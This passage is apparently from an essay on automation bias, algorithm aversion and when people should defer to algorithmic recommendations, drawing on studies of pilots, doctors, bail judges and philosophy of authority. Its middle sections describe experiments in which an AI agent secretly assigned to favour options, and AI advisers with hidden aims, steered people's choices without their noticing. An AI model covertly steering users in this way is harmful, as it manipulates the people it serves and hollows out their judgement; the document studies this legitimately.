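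That much influence may be reasonable, though. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average will usually be closer to the truth than either one. People tend to give advice a weight of only about 0.3, so the pathologists may have used advice better than most people do.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is a clearer test of strong bias, because participants formed their own judgement shortly before they received the advice. Each participant saw how often a stranger had cooperated in the past, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate now, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the stranger would very likely refuse, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when supposed AI advice encouraged cooperation. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This suggests that people acted against what they had just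 concluded because the advice was labelled as AI, although more than half of those with a firm view still rejected it.

#### Could this deference be rational?

An anonymous reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that people like the pathologists may be deferring for good reasons. Suppose an expert gives her own estimate a 60% chance of being correct and knows that the AI is correct 80% of the time. She would do well to follow the AI when they disagree, and it would be odd to call her biased. Rosbach and colleagues didn't control for confidence, so many of the 38 reversals could have been made for this reason. Strong bias would then occur only when people are sure that a system is wrong and follow it anyway, which may hardly ever happen.

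Jovchevski and colleagues make two replies. One is that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. A person's lack of confidence may explain why they trust a system too much, but it doesn't make the system more reliable.

Their other reply is an example in which a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the system was trained on data with too few people who have such incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually worked well for him. Even if he trusts the system more than himself, he has a good reason not to trust it here.

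The loan officer is a convincing example of bias because he ignores something specific that he knows about the system. The argument about excessive trust is harder to apply to the pathologists. Jovchevski and colleagues detect misplaced trust partly by checking whether decisions turned out wrong, but even well-placed trust in an imperfect system will sometimes lead to wrong decisions. To judge whether an expert's trust was misplaced, we would need to know how reliable the AI was on similar images and what the expert could have known about that. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deferring to a system that reliably outperforms people can be rational, and they morally criticize people who had grounds to think the output was wrong.

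### The Anthropic trial

The tasks in the experiments with pilots, pathologists and radiologists all had correct answers, so researchers could identify bad deference by counting mistakes. Susan's choice between a specialist and someone who would hold the team together has no correct answer. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that measures how much an AI agent influences decisions of this kind.

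*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by researchers from the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, examines the common assumption that when analysts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. To find out whether this was true, the researchers recruited 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with estimating what effect something had.

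Each analyst had data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

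On the way to a recommendation, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity by crop yield per hectare, or by yield for the money spent on running the farm;
- compare farms by adjusting for the differences between them, or by *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares how two groups changed over time;
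- assess the effect for all members, or only for the farms that had enrolled;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

Some of these matters involve values, even though they look purely technical. An analyst who counts every farm equally gives a smallholder's improvement the same importance as a large producer's. Someone who cares mainly about the total harvest would choose differently, and neither would be making a mistake.

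According to KIberblick's German article on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A coin flip also determined which side it argued for on the final recommendation, and the analysts knew nothing about this.

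#### How far they followed the agent

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. They went against the agent in the other 14%, and since the coin was equally likely to assign the agent either option, we would expect them to have agreed with it by luck in about another 14%. That leaves 72% of decisions in which the analysts would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way (assuming that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent). This matches the effect of 72 percentage points that Herdağdelen and colleagues found by comparing analysts whose agents favoured opposite options.

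Many analysts probably had no opinion when they first heard the agent's. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent expressed its preference before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed.

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference changed the probability of recommending a given policy by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. However, the trial was less able to detect an effect on the recommendation than on the analytical decisions, because each analyst made only one recommendation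 but four analytical decisions.

The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's four analytical preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst could therefore compare the final estimate with the board's threshold and draw her own conclusion, but the estimate already depended on choices that the agent had largely settled. A recruiter who chooses freely among candidates that a filter has already selected is in a similar position.

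Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done by a comparison group without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without AI. An employer who looked only at errors and speed would have good reason to give analysts the agent, but would not see that it was also making most of their judgement calls.

#### What the trial can and can't establish

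Ordinary users don't secretly instruct their agents to argue for one side. Without such instructions, an agent might present both options more evenly, and people might follow it less. But it would probably still favour some options. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The study used coin flips to vary which option each agent favoured, but in ordinary use a thousand analysts with the same agent might all hear arguments for the same option.

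The researchers also registered their analysis plan late, after 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most impressive result. The effect on the four analytical decisions is so large that the late registration hardly matters there, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants were new to agriculture. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People who know agriculture well might have firmer opinions about how to measure a farm's productivity.

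Even so, the trial could measure the agent's influence when both options were defensible, which the earlier experiments could not. Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting wrong recommendations, and that definition is useless in such cases. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead randomised the agent's preference. If the analysts' own views had determined their choices, this preference would have made no difference.

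In this trial, a coin toss mostly determined the choices. This matters for authorship because, following Raz, we could expect a choice between two reasonable options to reveal the most about what the chooser values.

The analysts may still have exercised judgement. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded them or they simply went along with it. An analyst who thinks about a good argument for counting every farm equally and agrees with it has considered the matter, just as a peer reviewer can own a criticism that a model wrote. But most of these analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite argument too. They resemble a judge who hears only one side's lawyer and may follow every step and sincerely agree, but whose verdict depends mostly on which lawyer she heard. The researchers attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and the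 agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

We also can't tell whether the analysts would have resisted a human colleague. People often adopt the first proposal in a meeting, and KIberblick compares the agent's influence to this kind of anchoring. The trial had no group in which a person made the same arguments, so it can't establish that people defer to agents *because* they are agents.

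### Do people know?

When Herdağdelen and colleagues later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent had an assigned preference. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

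These numbers don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. An analyst asked why she weighted farms equally would normally give a reason, and she might not think to mention where she first heard it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. The question about ownership concerned the final recommendation, on which the agent had less direct influence. An analyst who largely accepted the agent's method and then decided for herself what to recommend could truthfully say that the recommendation was more hers.

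A study of estate agents gives more direct evidence that people can fail to recognise an influence on their judgement. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, researchers gave agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it influenced the students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. No software made a recommendation in this study, but the result suggests that expertise can help people give plausible explanations for judgements that had other causes.

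People may also find advice helpful without noticing that it has made their choices worse. In a September 2026 experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed one of the four options in each scenario to be the best. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same aim and used established techniques of influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the two advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

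It is therefore risky to measure how much people rely on AI by asking them. Turner argues that when people disclose how they used AI, they may be honest and still leave out most of its influence.

### Does expertise protect people?

Some evidence suggests that experts resist bad recommendations. If they did so reliably, organisations could leave difficult decisions to them. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists with more professional experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, depended less on the AI. *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, an article on automation bias among trainee doctors, cites several studies in which people experienced at a task valued an algorithm's output less than non-experts did.

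Other results suggest that expertise does not reliably protect people from these errors. A later study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. 凤凰网 reports that in the Anthropic trial, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

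One possible explanation is that experts differ in how they use the tool. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who completed the same data-science assessment with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. People who delegated more of the work finished more of it, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and got less done as a result. The study is small, but it suggests that expertise helps when people take the time to use it, and that they finish less work when they do. An expert with a deadline may well decide not to take that time.

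### People also reject good recommendations

People do not always follow software's recommendations. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Had they always followed the tool, they would have at least matched it, but they frequently overrode it even when its predictions were confident.

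This is an example of people using a good system too little, which researchers often call *algorithm aversion*. In the standard reference on it, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to avoid it afterwards, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that both aversion and automation bias exist, and warn against concluding that people always rely on automation too much.

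In experiments on public administration in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm. They also looked for *selective adherence*, in which people accept advice when it fits what they already believe. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers didn't find this pattern among civil servants they tested soon after a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to such bias.

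Because of selective adherence, a person who often overrides a system may still not be judging cases well. An officer might accept every high-risk score for young men from one neighbourhood and question those for people who remind him of his own family. He would look independent in the statistics, and his decisions would reflect his own attitudes, but he wouldn't be weighing the evidence in each case.

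People can also be selective in a more thoughtful way. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Participants most often chose the adviser that reasoned from the values they cared about but recommended the opposite decision (40% of the time). They were also cautious about giving an AI more control. For new tasks, they refused all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

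These choices were hypothetical, and people who say they want their views challenged may not ask for a challenge when they have work to finish. The analysts in the Anthropic trial often didn't ask their agent for the other side's best argument, though they could have done so at any time.

The conflicting results partly reflect differences between the tasks. Radiologists have a practised opinion about an X-ray, so they notice when advice contradicts it and have a view of their own to defend. Analysts who are new to farming may not have an opinion about yield per hectare until the agent gives them one. The agent also presents arguments, whereas the pathologists' software displayed only a number. No experiment here varied all of these features together, so we can't say which matters most. However, a person's willingness to reject advice in one setting is weak evidence of what they will do in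 another.

### What happens at work?

There is no single rate of uncritical acceptance, because the percentages in these experiments count different things. The 75% for pilots is the share who made one specific mistake after one wrong instruction. The 7% for pathologists is a share of all their AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Earlier medical studies found similar rates of 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* found that wrong decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. The 86% in the Anthropic trial is a rate of agreement, not of mistakes.

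It is hard to tell from an employer's records how often people accept recommendations without judging them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. A reviewer who judged every case correctly would approve 950, and one who never read anything would approve all 1,000. An approval rate of 97% could come from a conscientious reviewer who missed some errors or from someone who rejected 30 cases at random. This is why the British regulator had to look at how hiring managers treated red, amber and green applicants before it could conclude that the managers were rubber-stamping.

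Some evidence does come from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs. The clinicians had the trace and could have read it themselves. That error rate is alarming, though they did catch roughly three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses.

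Experimental conditions differ from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that their participants were less diligent than they would be with real patients, because nothing depended on the result and the images came without clinical background. On the other hand, a ten-second countdown creates a different kind of time pressure from a day with a hundred specimens waiting. The Anthropic analysts worked with their agent for about an hour, so we can't tell whether after a month they would be more critical because they had seen it make mistakes, or would stop asking questions because it had usually been right.

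People at work also sometimes accept a recommendation to protect themselves, even when they don't trust it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many respondents didn't consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting what a person would do, but preferred to use them because they reduced the personal and professional risk of the decision. Doctors in the United States face a similar pressure from NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. A doctor who prescribes against its recommendations may be flagged as an "overprescriber" and could, in the worst case, lose their licence. A doctor may therefore follow the software even after considering the patient carefully and reaching a different conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, because the doctor isn't deferring out of misplaced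 trust, but the patient still gets the decision that the software recommended.

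## Does it matter that nobody judged if the algorithm is usually right?

A patient who gets the right treatment may not care whether her doctor weighed the evidence or followed the software. If the software is right more often than the doctor, she might prefer a doctor who defers to it. Experiments on automation bias tend to make deference look unwise because researchers usually test what people do with wrong recommendations. Most recommendations from a good system are right, and a person who insists on judging every case may wrongly override some of them.

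### Formulas, judges and doctors

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this problem in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of combining information about a person, such as test scores and a case history. A clinician can weigh the information in their head, or someone can put it into a fixed formula. Meehl collected about twenty studies of how well each method predicted outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

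In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, where we might expect human judgement to help most.

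These studies compared people with formulas, but an employer who buys decision support needs to know whether a person who sees the recommendation and can override it improves the decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) investigated this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there see an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

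Two problems make it hard to tell whether a judge's overrides are any good. First, a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges' cases show how the kinds of defendants that strict judges detain tend to behave when released.

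On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have and 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin.

The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates. The difference seems to be in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release, although that case was almost no guide to what the current defendant would do.

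Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse employees. But they also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they have more expertise.

Software now has a large lead over doctors on some medical tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 凤凰网 reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general practitioners and general internists who could consult references. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS,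 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), puts the number of these cases at 304 and the accuracy of doctors without references at 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, since specialists or teams usually handle cases as difficult as those from the journal, and Microsoft didn't test any specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't establish what would happen to patients. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result with real records. In a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency cases. Patients with rare diseases often see a generalist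 first, so a lead of this size over generalists matters even if specialists would have narrowed it.

### When does overriding help?

Suppose a decision has only two options, such as releasing or detaining someone. If the system is wrong, overriding it gives the right answer, and if the system is right, overriding it gives the wrong one. Overriding therefore helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the system gets *R* cases right, and a reviewer overrides *k* recommendations of which *w* were wrong, then

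new total = *R* + *w* − (*k* − *w*) = *R* + 2*w* − *k*,

which is greater than *R* only when *w* is more than half of *k*.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer overrides 15 of its recommendations, correcting 6 of the system's 10 errors but changing 9 right answers to wrong ones, so the total falls to 87. The reviewer has some skill at finding errors, because the system was wrong in 40% of the cases she picked, four times the rate expected from picking at random, but the results would still be better without her.

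The same reviewer would be useful with a weaker system. She overrides 60% of its errors and 10% of its right answers. If those rates stayed the same, 1,000 decisions would turn out as follows:

| System's accuracy | Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| 90% | 900 | 60 | 90 | 870 |
| 99% | 990 | 6 | 99 | 897 |

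The reviewer breaks even when the system is about 86% accurate. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a sensible reviewer would override the system less often as it improved. But she would have to know that it had improved, and many reviewers never find out how their decisions turned out.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose that in each of the 15 overrides, a doctor removed a mole that the software had called harmless. She caught six cancers and did nine unnecessary operations, and most of us would think the overrides were worthwhile. How often she has to be right for overriding to be worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, just as the threshold for labelling a mole does.

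The standard is stricter when there are more than two options. A doctor who correctly rejects the system's diagnosis still has to find the right one. If she manages this half the time, the system has to be wrong in more than two thirds of the cases she overrides for her overrides to improve accuracy.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still help by overriding it selectively. If she overrides only 5 of the 100 recommendations, and the system was wrong in 4 of them, the number of correct decisions rises from 90 to 93. In Meehl's famous example of a good override, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula because it cannot account for his injury.

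Something similar can happen in hospitals. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy. The patient can't walk on level surfaces, and the recommendation may look reasonable from the medical record. But the patient's home has stairs at the entrance and more up to the bedroom. A nurse can find this out in a minute by asking.

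Most overrides aren't this clear. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians tend to find too many exceptions. The worse bail judges fit this description, as they seem to have used extra information badly. So it isn't enough to tell people to override the system whenever they know something it doesn't.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person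 made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

People working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when the people were better to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

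Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The table above suggests another possible reason. A better system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change, so the reviewer becomes less useful even if their skill stays the same.

Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The second comparison also relies on the minority of experiments that tested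 the AI alone. Still, the two reviews reached the same conclusion with different methods and almost no papers in common.

There is some evidence that people do better when they can talk to the system. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. In a second dataset, people who received advice with explanations but couldn't reply did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

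Most decision-support systems give one-way advice, so the second result better fits the situation of a bail judge or a recruiter with a ranked list. The first is encouraging for newer tools, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was only moderately better than the people who used it. We can't assume that conversation would help as much when the system is much better than its users. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI divided the work between them, but this finding was exploratory, and the improvement may have other causes.

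People might also improve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most experiments lacked features that would help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. It found tentative evidence that studies with this feedback had better results.

There is fairly good evidence for deferring to an algorithm when a question has a right answer and the algorithm is clearly better than the person at finding it. Most people who override such an algorithm will make the results worse, although a minority will improve them. But someone has to decide what counts as right. In the bail study, judges were already required by law to predict misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues kept each judge's release rate fixed. Their results don't show how many people a city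 should detain, because that depends on how we weigh a defendant's freedom against the safety of others.

### Raz on following an authority

Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of their own life, also had a theory of when we should let someone else decide. His *normal justification thesis*, in *The Morality of Freedom*, is roughly that someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by accepting their directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. Raz was mainly interested in governments, but he also applied the idea to experts. If you want to cook a good Chinese meal and your friend is an excellent Chinese cook, following her instructions serves your own purpose.

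Raz thought that an authority's directive should replace your own assessment, not be added to it as one more consideration. His argument resembles the override calculation. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you in some area, and you know nothing about which cases it gets wrong. You decide to give its view extra weight but still follow your own when you feel strongly enough. You then make mistakes as rarely as the authority does in the cases where you end up agreeing with it, but as often as you always did in the cases where you still disagree, so you can match its accuracy only by following it every time.

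This doesn't require blind obedience. Raz distinguished *clear* mistakes from *great* ones. If you add up thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, there is clearly a mistake, though it may be tiny. But a total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until you redo the sum. A person can therefore follow an authority and still refuse to act on its clear mistakes, since noticing them doesn't require redoing the work. The patient with the stairs is such a case.

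Algorithmic advice sometimes meets Raz's standard easily. A doctor wants to find cancers, and a program has a long record of finding more of them than she does in patients like hers. If she follows it, she is acting on her own reasons by the best means available. On Raz's view, deferring can be a way of exercising judgement. She is also still the author of much of the decision, because she chose the aim, understands what the program is for, and knows why she relies on it.

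The argument fails if the system serves someone else's reasons. Janhonen and colleagues mention a lawsuit against United Healthcare, an American insurer, over an algorithm that allegedly kept choosing the cheapest discharge plan. If the allegation is true, the algorithm may have been very reliable at saving money, but a doctor who followed it would not have acted better on her own reasons, which concern the patient's recovery.

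The appeal to accuracy also fails where values are contested. When Susan has to choose between the brilliant specialist and the person who would hold the team together, a ranking can't be more accurate than she is, because there is no correct answer. It could at most predict what she, or most recruiters, would choose.

A third difficulty is that a system's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the case at hand. A system that gets 846 of 900 ordinary cases right, and 54 of 100 unusual ones, is 90% accurate overall. A doctor who would get 70 of the unusual cases right should trust herself on those and the system on the rest, if she can tell them apart. Jovchevski and colleagues' loan officer was in this position when he deferred to a system that he knew had too little data on applicants with irregular incomes. If nobody has measured how the system performs on a kind of case,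 we can't use the thesis to justify following it there.

Raz later added that the thesis applies only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Most of us, for example, would rather choose our own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one. But this condition mainly protects people deciding about their own lives. A patient may prefer to choose for herself between surgery and monitoring, even if software would predict her satisfaction better than she can. It is much harder for her doctor to claim a similar right to decide for himself, since his mistakes would affect her body.

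### Does deferring damage the person who defers?

Jovchevski and colleagues object to deference only when someone has evidence that the output is wrong and follows it anyway. They argue, among other things, that such deference interferes with the person's autonomy.

Jovchevski and colleagues imagine an experienced radiologist whose software labels a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for many years. Both are well-known warning signs, so he concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. But he believes the software is more authoritative than he is, so he discharges the patient without follow-up. They say that his action is inconsistent with his own belief about the nodule, and that autonomous people don't act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible.

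The inconsistency disappears if the radiologist is less sure of himself. He may think, "It looks malignant to me, but the software is right more often than I am, so it is probably benign." Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this can be consistent, so for such cases they argue instead that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs. If a person keeps abandoning correct judgements for incorrect outputs and never trusts the system any less, at some point we should doubt whether they are using that ability.

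This seems right, but it only applies to people who can find out whether they were correct. A radiologist who discharges a patient and hears nothing more cannot learn from any error he made. His trust in the software may be mistaken and still be just as autonomous.

Jovchevski and colleagues' remaining argument on autonomy is that algorithms can change how people see themselves. If an employer requires staff to write a long justification whenever they override the algorithm, but none when they agree with it, staff get less practice at weighing evidence themselves. Over time, they may stop regarding themselves as people whose judgement matters. There is some evidence that people think more highly of advice when it comes from a computer. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students rated identical reasoning as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert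 system than when they thought it came from a human adviser.

These are real harms to professionals, and it would be worth giving something up to avoid them. But people can recognize their own limits and keep their self-respect. A doctor doesn't feel diminished by having to send blood to a laboratory to measure potassium. And if the software really is better at reading scans, protecting radiologists' sense of authority would mean asking patients to accept more missed cancers. The autonomy argument is stronger when it concerns skills that patients will need their doctors to have later, for instance when the software fails.

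### Is there a duty to judge?

Jovchevski and colleagues' argument about duty focuses more on the people affected. It begins with the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many philosophers hold that a machine can't appreciate the value of a human life, so a person must exercise moral judgement before anyone is killed. A person who merely approves what the machine recommends doesn't exercise that judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues think the resulting errors are even more troubling than the same errors by a fully autonomous system, since somebody was there to prevent them and didn't use their judgement.

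The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *first-order* reason concerns the case itself, such as the nodule's spiky edges. A *second-order* reason concerns whose view to follow, such as the software's good record. Jovchevski and colleagues say that people in high-stakes roles have a duty to justify their actions with first-order reasons. On this view, if there was evidence that the output was wrong, it isn't enough to say that the system has usually been right.

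The software's general accuracy is certainly not a good enough reason for the radiologist to have done nothing after seeing two warning signs, when a follow-up scan would have cost little. But second-order reasons are sometimes the best reasons a person has. Suppose he could tell the patient, "I thought it looked suspicious. In nodules with edges like yours, from people who smoke, the software misses 1 cancer in 200, and I miss 1 in 20." This explanation concerns her case and shows why following the software was in her interest. She might reasonably complain if he had overruled it.

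The argument also works only if the human's role is to treat recommendations as open to question. Armies and hospitals give roughly that reason for keeping people in the loop. But someone who favours deferring to the algorithm will ask whether they should keep people there, and an argument from the purpose of the role can't answer that.

The case for the duty is much stronger when the decision includes a moral question. A good record at predicting who will miss a court date can't by itself justify detaining someone, because a judge must also decide whether the risk is serious enough to take away a person's freedom. Predictive accuracy doesn't answer that question, so anyone who cites only the system's record has left part of the decision unjustified.

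### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka thinks something is missing even if an AI reaches exactly the conclusions human experts would have. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people facing life-altering decisions are owed *recognition respect*, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe every moral agent simply as a person. A judge who sends someone to prison for life should see that particular person, understand what the sentence will do to their life, and take responsibility for imposing it, rather than just report a system's output.

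A defender of AI might reply that a system treats people as equals if it treats them all alike. Susienka answers that such a system would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone. Judges and doctors also have duties to particular people because of their roles, including the duty to face and make hard decisions about them.

This is a good explanation of why many people would be upset to learn that nobody had read their asylum claim, even if the result was correct. But much of what Susienka asks for is compatible with deferring to an algorithm on facts. A doctor can rely on software for a diagnosis, consider what the treatment would mean for this patient, decide with her whether to go ahead, and sit with her when the news is bad. Susienka doubts that a human signature on an AI's decision is enough, and the evidence on rubber-stamping supports that doubt, but this doctor does much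 more than sign.

Recognition can also do harm, usually to someone other than the person recognized. A city might keep its bail judges because defendants deserve to face a person, but if the judges' overrides increase crime by people on release, more people become victims. Defendants may be worse off too, because a city that predicted misconduct more accurately could release more of them without any increase in misconduct. A human decision also doesn't guarantee recognition, since a tired judge with a full list may barely look at the defendant.

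Susienka accepts that the loss may sometimes be worth it, and that a person from a group that courts have treated unfairly may prefer an AI judge. She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and thinks the public should deliberate about which ones. She suggests that these cases will probably concern liberty, health and relationships. Health is also where the case for deferring to an algorithm is strongest, so the public would face a difficult choice there.

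### Individual justice and conscience

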